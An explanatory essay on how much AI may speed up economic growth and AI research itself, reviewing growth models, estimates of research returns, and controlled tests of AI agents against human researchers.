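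Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it. Jones supposes that AI makes software free and unlimited. The economy would get the full benefit but would still need food, buildings, transport and medical care. In another of his illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%.

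A short formula shows where such numbers come from. If a part of the economy becomes unlimited and the rest stays as it is, output multiplies by

(1 / (1 − share))^(s / (1 − s))

where share is that part's initial share of spending and s is the elasticity of substitution, which has to be below 1.

| Part that becomes unlimited | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
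| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

The 19% gain corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5 the same automation would double output, and at 0.8 it would multiply output by 16. The elasticity therefore matters a great deal for AI that can do half of all work, but little for software, whose 2% share is too small to produce a very large gain at any value in the table. The formula also leaves out the workers whom automation frees for other work. If office workers can take up some of the tasks that remain scarce, the gain is larger than the table suggests, though retraining them will not relieve every shortage.

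Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), built a model of gradual automation in both production and research and fitted it to American data since 1950. They found that if machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, nearly all the productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. In an early version of the paper, future output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would otherwise have been. A later version, still marked preliminary, also projects a slow acceleration.

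A summary published by Princeton (2026) describes three scenarios that diverge completely over centuries. With full automation, income becomes infinite in about two centuries. If some tasks always stay with people, growth eventually slows. In the intermediate scenario, human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income. Explosive growth takes decades to arrive in every scenario, even with full automation.

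*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, disputes the model's inputs. It gives the model's elasticity as 0.2 and its rate of automation as about 2% of tasks a year, and attributes nearly all of the slow growth to the elasticity. The post argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link, so the key question is how soon general-purpose robots will arrive. It also claims that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learn from one task to another. The effect on growth may be visible in recent data, but Jones's sources end between 2017 and 2023.

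The criticism of the data seems fair, since a rate of automation estimated from tractors and spreadsheets may be a poor guide to machines that can learn most jobs. The claim about elasticity goes too far. If robots could do all human work, an economy could relieve a shortage of labour by building more of them. But energy, land and time for experiments would still be scarce, and the elasticity would determine how much those shortages limit growth.

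The two camps are closer than their headline numbers suggest. Anton Korinek, who wrote the six-year simulation with three co-authors, has since written a paper with Jones and other colleagues, published by Anthropic's research institute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of modest, substantial and extreme changes in AI up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. The model takes the path of AI capabilities as given, so it doesn't predict which scenario will happen.

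### Nordhaus's tests

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus tried to settle the question of elasticity with data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Computing has become cheaper rapidly for decades. If it can easily replace other things, consumers and firms should switch to it as its price falls, so its share of spending and of the capital stock should grow. If it can't, its share of spending will shrink, as food's has.

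If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should also be speeding up, and capital should be taking a rising share of national income. Nordhaus checked several such indicators and concluded that a singularity was not near, because most of them did not show the expected pattern.

These tests are more useful than most arguments on the subject because they can fail, and anybody can repeat them with new figures. But they only measure how well past computers replaced other inputs. A spreadsheet needs a person to use it, so as spreadsheets get cheaper, the person's time becomes the scarce input. An AI worker that can do the whole job might be a much closer substitute, but data from before large language models were widely used can't show whether it is. The signs would also come late if growth followed the curve in the six-year simulation, where most of the change happens near the end.

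### Faster research without faster output

All the models described so far assume that an AI system has one level of ability for research and everything else. Cunningham and colleagues instead model narrow and broad capabilities separately. In their model, only the narrow ones feed back into research, so algorithms can improve at an accelerating pace while output growth barely changes.

The effect on output depends on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over to broad capabilities, and on whether that share is falling. If efficiency doubled in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and each doubling made AI 20% more useful to the rest of the economy, its usefulness would grow faster and faster. But if the three doublings added 20%, 10% and 5%, its usefulness would grow at a nearly steady 1.5% to 1.6% a month. AI research could therefore show a self-sustaining acceleration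 while the rest of the economy showed nothing unusual.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities, because much of AI's recent progress has come on work that a computer can check, such as optimising code. A computer cannot check in the same way how well someone runs a hospital ward or a sales department, and data on how people do these jobs well are scarce. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but this has not transformed most jobs.

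The clean division is a simplification, as they admit. Mathematics, programming and parts of chemistry are also easy to check, and progress there, such as a new battery material, would be valuable in itself. Narrow research could also lead to a method that removes the division, such as a way for models to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do. The division still affects how to read the evidence, because impressive results on research tasks don't establish that growth will follow, and research may be accelerating even while growth figures look ordinary. It also affects the six-year simulation, which requires AI to do tasks outside software as well, even if only 5% of them.

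### Objections and replies

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, is the broadest review of the case against very fast growth. They asked whether AI could speed up world growth about tenfold, a jump comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and examined nine counterarguments, most of which they judged unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence in it was unjustified. They left open how strongly governments would regulate AI, how far physical bottlenecks would slow production, how much superhuman ability is worth, and how quickly automation would proceed.

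Physical limits are the most fundamental objection. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, which by their count became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, with power plants, which have become only modestly more efficient and can't improve much further. Thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat a plant can turn into work, and greater intelligence can't change that limit. Aghion and colleagues also consider a superintelligent AI that improves all thinking without limit but can't raise productivity in physical tasks beyond some maximum. In that case, output has no singularity and may not even grow much.

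The reply is that the quantity produced can keep growing even when efficiency can't. An economy that can't build a better power plant can still build more of them, and machines could build them much faster than people do now. Aghion and colleagues accept that growth could still accelerate if all the remaining tasks were automated at low cost and improved somewhat. Physical limits do rule out a literal singularity, but they don't determine whether growth would level off at 3% a year or at 30%. That difference would matter more to people alive at the time than whether a singularity is possible.

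A related objection is that the remaining ideas may be hard to find, whoever is looking. An AI could avoid most of the years that people now spend learning what others have discovered before they can add to it. But, in an image from Aghion and colleagues, this might fix the problem with the fishermen without changing "what is in the pond". The objection has no general reply because it is a claim about β, which researchers have to estimate separately for each field.

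Electricity is a precedent for slow adoption. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. Conversable Economist expects AI's gains to take a few decades too, partly because organisations and politics have to change. However, factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, and an AI worker that can do an entire job might need much less rebuilding. It could join a company through the same software its human colleagues use, and new companies could start with AI workers and never hire people for those jobs. This argument is strongest for work done at a computer. In a hospital or on a building site, people would still have to redesign the work and often change the law.

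Slow adoption also delays growth in output more than it holds back the research loop, because an AI developer can use its own model the day it finishes training.

Governments could choose to stop or slow the process. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years. The usual reason to doubt a permanent halt is that a country which held back alone would give up a great deal of income and fall behind its rivals, so regulation would have to be nearly worldwide to last. Delay is more plausible, because opponents can block a data centre without a world agreement, and a loop that depends on a steady supply of new chips can lose years to local disputes.

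Another, subtler economic objection comes from a model in the appendix to Aghion and colleagues' paper. In the model, each invention needs two steps, one that AI can do instantly and one that still requires people. If new inventions come so quickly that each is obsolete almost at once, nobody can earn enough from one to pay for the human step, and progress slows. The problem goes away if AI can do both steps, so it applies to the period when automation is nearly but not quite complete.

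The remaining limit on growth in computing is money. The computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010, far faster than any economy. If spending on chips started at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would reach 27% after three years and exceed the whole of output soon after the fourth. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Growth in computing has to slow sharply unless AI has made the economy much larger by then, or chips much cheaper.

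In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which includes this constraint explicitly. It combines three parts that economists and AI researchers had usually kept separate. In the first, investment in chips and software research determines how much effective computation is available for AI. In the second, more effective computation lets AI do more tasks. The third is a model of the whole economy, in which output has to be divided between consumption and several kinds of investment, each of which is costly to expand quickly. People in the model look ahead, so if they expect AI to do much of the world's work soon, they invest heavily before AI's own earnings could fund the investment.

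That answers part of the objection, since spending on chips doesn't have to wait for growth in output. But the outcome then depends on what investors expect, and real investors don't know how much computation it will take to automate a job. GATE's users have to choose that amount themselves. The model's interactive version is better suited to comparing assumptions than to predicting when something will happen.

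Cunningham and colleagues point out that the money loop can also work inside a single company, with revenue taking the place of GDP. A better model brings in more customers, whose payments fund more chips and data for the next model. They add up three effects: AI improving algorithms directly, revenue paying for training and data, and revenue paying for the computation that research uses. If these came to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the total of 1.1 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although none of the three is enough alone. A company is small compared with the economy, so it can keep growing this way for years before the size of the economy limits it. At present, however, AI developers fund most of their spending with money from outside investors rather than sales, and the loop would weaken if those investors became less willing to invest.

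## Estimates from past records of research

In the standard model, AI progress accelerates by itself if the return to research, r, is above 1. Researchers cannot observe r directly, but they can estimate it from how fast a technology has improved and how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Estimates for the American economy as a whole are far below 1. Most estimates for software are above 1, but few remain above 1 when computation is counted as part of the research effort.

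### Dividing one growth rate by another

In Jones's equation, technology grows in the long run at λ/β times the rate of research effort, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of the technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5.

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues used this kind of comparison to ask whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed their data. American productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom's own method gives 0.32. At an r of 0.32, doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort.

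The evidence for this well-known result is weaker than it looks. Bloom's group measured effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, although a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. Effort and productivity also rose so closely together that 67 years of data are only about as useful as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual statistical standard, that this measure of effort had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r assumes, reasonably, that research raises productivity.

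### Returns in software

The same survey estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 55% a year | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
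| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Chess has by far the best records, with 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of the tests that developers ran. It also shows how badly simple division can mislead. The number of tests grew by 23% a year, so dividing gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 that comes from fitting the whole equation. Division works best when growth is steady, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The same record therefore puts chess on either side of the threshold, depending on the method. (The range for chess in the table is calculated from its standard error.)

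For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. For the logic solvers, even that rate is a guess, based on a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware and on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought started from these estimates and added others. For algorithms in general, they compared a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. They argued that the figures for AI leave out progress from fine-tuning and similar work on a trained model, which multiplies the gains from better training and might double r. Measures of efficiency also mostly miss new abilities, which might double r again.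 Their best guess was an r of roughly 1 to 4.

Both omissions are real, but the size of each correction is a judgement. Fine-tuning also took a growing amount of work, and if the count of effort leaves any of it out, adding it would bring r back down. Another difficulty is that most of the estimates measure the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of AI workers depends on the computing power needed to run one. In image recognition, the two fell at nearly the same rate, halving every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running.

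A high r does not cause acceleration on its own. Davidson earlier estimated r for computer hardware at about 7, which may be too high. Hardware improved quickly for decades without an explosion because people designed the chips, and better chips did not increase the number of designers.

### What counts as research effort

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

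Ho and Whitfill have much less confidence in these numbers. They measured effort by counting published papers, and a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, which let information skip some of a network's layers, came largely from computer vision and are now standard in language models. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies has the same weakness, because the companies also use academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

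Papers also leave out the computation that researchers use for experiments, and this omission matters more. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's records since late 2022. In continuous yearly rates, the company's computation grew by 1.3 (a factor of 3.7), its staff by 0.85 (a factor of 2.3) and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1 (a factor of three). Computation accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight:

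growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

That estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, but it describes a company that keeps buying chips. If AI workers multiply on a fixed stock of chips, only the labour part of research effort grows. Doubling the labour then raises total effort by 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The effective return falls to a third of r, or about 0.32. The same correction lowers the estimates of 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. To accelerate on software alone, AI research would need an uncorrected r above 3, and only the upper part of Forethought's range is that high.

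The weight of two thirds is uncertain but plausible. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computation, so computation's share was 59%, or about 75% in a fuller accounting. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

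Cutting the return to a third assumes that labour and computation can replace each other moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity is higher, AI researchers can make up for scarce computation by choosing and designing experiments better, and r > 1 is enough for acceleration. If it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case a fixed human staff would also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, so in their model whether progress accelerates depends almost entirely on the elasticity.

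One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computation and employees from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using much more computation per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. This comparison gave an estimate of 2.58.

A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so research depends on how many of these a company can run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

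The two versions give opposite answers because the price falls in the first and rises in the second. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest models come to need a hundred times as many calculations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its budget on computation. In the first version, which uses the price of a calculation, the company is buying far more computation as it gets cheaper and using it in place of staff. In the second, which uses the price of a full-size experiment, the company keeps paying the higher price because staff are no substitute for computation.

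The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is very different, with only about 10% of development computation going to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio also fixes the number of full-size experiments. The first estimate is insecure too, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently. The lower figure is below the level at which labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

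The second version would be less discouraging if small experiments predicted well how large models behave. A company that can learn the same thing from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many runs with the same amount of computation. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, and that more research could plausibly improve the method. If AI workers kept making experiments smaller, the shortage of computation would keep easing even without new chips.

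### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates also need a figure for progress in algorithms. For language models, most researchers take it from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 230 models. It estimates that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or doubled every eight months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improved components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements, including the change in basic design, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so combining published improvements this way exaggerates progress. Even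 with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total factor was under 100.

They found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computation used to train a typical notable model in 2023 gives a 352-fold gap. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and all other improvements add a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to a gain of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the transformer and the better balance, which both matter more as training runs grow.

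The exact numbers depend on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. But the direction of the result is a serious problem for estimates of r, because the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of ever larger transformers that all include one improvement, which halves the computation they need. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always exactly twice as efficient, so their efficiency doesn't grow. The estimate of r would therefore be positive with the first baseline and zero with the second.

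Gains of this kind would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing, because companies could no longer train the larger models that produce them. Researchers might also overlook good ideas whose advantage only appears in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a limit set by the available computation. A million AI researchers could then invent excellent algorithms, but there would not be enough chips to use them.

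Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If their stock of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody knows how much they would find, because the companies with the most researchers have never had to look for such algorithms.

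### What one more point of ability would have to add

Cunningham and colleagues put estimates like these together to ask whether AI research has already reached the threshold. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. In their calculation, progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

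They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. They set the last term to 6.5, the number of points a model gains when its training computation rises by a factor of 2.72 (about 4.5 points per doubling). They treat a gain in algorithmic efficiency as equal to the same gain in computation. The middle term must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

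This is because a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a new model's score by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 1%. With a return of 1, that eventually produces another 1% gain in efficiency, and the loop sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15%.

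To see how much each point actually adds, they looked at a 16-point rise, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Later, Anthropic staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point

At that rate, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on. The feedback more than doubles the original improvement, but each further gain is smaller and the effect shrinks toward zero. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

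Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also covers only how much faster people work, while research effort includes computation too. If labour makes up a third of effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several published rates. Keeping their other assumptions, including a yearly tripling of research effort, these rates give very different thresholds:

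| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Effort each ECI point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (large training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (including work after the main training run) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (the highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a response of 9% would be enough, though 3% would not. The finding that AI research is below the threshold is therefore more likely right than wrong, but it doesn't have a large margin of safety.

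The other inputs are also partly guesses. The figure of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms give the same benefit at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict. The estimated growth of research effort leaves out the computation used to run AI researchers, because no company publishes it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Including this increase would raise the estimated growth of effort and lower r, by an amount that depends on how small the share was initially.

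### Why the trend may still cross the threshold

An average over 16 points can hide a sharp rise near the end. If the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, the average gain would be 9% per point, but each of the later points would have added about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

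Cunningham and colleagues infer that one more ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI workers, based on older estimates of how far extra computation when running a model can replace a better model. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. For each point to add 15% to total effort, that share would have to be about half if a point is worth 30% more AI workers, while even the whole budget would barely be enough if it is worth 15%. The share may therefore be a better early sign than the benchmark scores of new models, and companies could publish it without revealing how their models work.

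### What records of human research leave out

People did almost all the research in these records. Whitfill and Wu, for instance, assume that AI contributed nothing before 2025. To apply the results to AI workers, Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that people, AI and computation combine into one quantity, research effort, and that a given amount of it produces the same progress whatever it consists of. Past data can't be used to test this assumption.

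The records also don't measure how quickly AI takes over more research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration depends on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. That share was close to 100% for nearly the whole period, so past data are little help in predicting how it will change.

Full automation might also multiply research effort a thousandfold within months, whereas effort grew about 5% a year in the American economy and doubled or tripled each year at AI companies. No record shows whether λ and β would stay the same at that pace. Even within the observed range, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β better than either value alone. In the four software fields with little data, the central estimates of λ are all above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Few people who have managed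 a research team would believe that. The ratio may still be roughly right, but the forecast length of each doubling also depends on the separate values of λ and β.

Experiments could answer some of these questions more directly. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers as the labour, which would cost less than hiring people and would measure the kind of workers these questions are about. A company could also ask its research managers, at even lower cost, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both. Their answers would only be opinions, but these managers have to divide a real budget between researchers and computation.

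## Controlled tests of AI as a researcher

Controlled tests give AI and people the same work and compare the results, which shows what AI adds to research more directly than past records do. By late 2026, the best models could match or beat experts at improving code and small training runs, where a computer scores every attempt. They did worse at planning research and deciding which findings matter. Few tests cover planning and judgement, and most last hours or days, while a research project can take months.

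### Trials with programmers

In a randomised trial published in July 2025 by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The 16 developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

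Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake still matters, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies is employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less, though neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers stayed away because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50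 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing people and tasks. It estimated a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. But any such correction requires guessing how people who never took part would have done.

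METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned which AI model they used. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comes close to measuring how much more research people get done with a better model, which the feedback-loop calculation needs. But the study was a small pilot with a single task, and speeding up a script is the kind of work that AI does best.

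### Equal time

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found quick improvements and then stalled, while the experts kept making progress.

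Many tests of this length are too easy for newer models. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Outside evaluators therefore rely more on what AI companies tell them. METR wrote a text for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the report that Anthropic published with the model. METR judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It based the first judgement on one optimisation task, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

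### Equal money

Comparing AI agents with people by time is awkward, because an agent can use a great deal of computation in an hour. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon" instead. This is the budget at which AI and people would achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR worked out that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates for the other entries. It then gave AI agents up to $10,000 per run, including the cost of chips, to improve the March 2026 version.

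The improvements that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found all disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, giving them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. Both are small compared with the roughly $250,000 that people's work on the contest had cost by then.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what it would cost people to achieve a 1% improvement. If it cost $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The agents' improvements do not depend on that estimate, but some of them were of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, and those accounted for only 50% to 60% of the gain in speed. He described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the changes he would have rejected,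 such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the contest's target, worked only for that exact target.

METR did not test the models that came out soon afterwards, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested them in a related contest to train the model in fewer steps. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap, Claude Opus 5 54% and Claude Fable 5 82%.

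These results call for caution because the agents ran for different lengths of time, and catching up with a record is easier than setting one. But AI can also set records if it has enough computation. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had both beaten the best human result of 2,990 steps. The record fell to 2,930 after about 10,000 training runs. A short run is therefore a poor guide to what the same model can do with much more computation.

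### Easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why AI might lead at first and then fall behind. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and quick but can only reach the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. If h is the share of possible improvements that AI can find, then

share of improvements left = h × e^(−aX − pY) + (1 − h) × e^(−pY)

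where X is the money spent on AI, Y is the money spent on people, and a and p are the rates at which each finds improvements within reach. Suppose that AI can find half of all improvements and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (a = 1 and p = 0.1 per $1,000). The equation then gives these results:

| Budget | Found by AI alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
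| $2,200 | 44% | 20% |
| $6,900 | 50% | 50% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon is $6,900, but a second $6,900 run of the agent would find almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first $2,200 on AI and the rest on people. This achieves as much as people alone could with an extra $3,700, whether the whole budget is $20,000 or $100,000. AI of a given ability therefore brings a one-time gain, and research then continues at a human pace.

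A new model that can find improvements that earlier models couldn't brings another one-time gain. Whether these gains add up to a self-sustaining acceleration depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain beyond the current model's ability, which nobody knows.

Much of the evidence up to early 2026 fits this picture. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training run over two days. About 20 helped, together cutting the training time by around 11%. Karpathy found the gains real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun contest, two typical AI contributions sped up training by about 1% each. Muon, a training method that people developed there, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

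The model leaves out two ways AI could matter more. AI can help people work faster as well as replace them, and each human discovery can create new easy gains for AI. Companies also release AI models so often that a series of one-time gains could look like steady acceleration.

### Choosing experiments

Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, wrote the code. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing their experiments. The eight problems included choosing training data and making a model resist harmful prompts, and each attempt had up to 40 hours on one chip.

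Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time each participant needed to reach a given result. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best human attempt at each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so AI would probably do even better with an equal budget.

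This efficiency score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting faster at matching what an expert can achieve, but their lead over experts is growing slowly.

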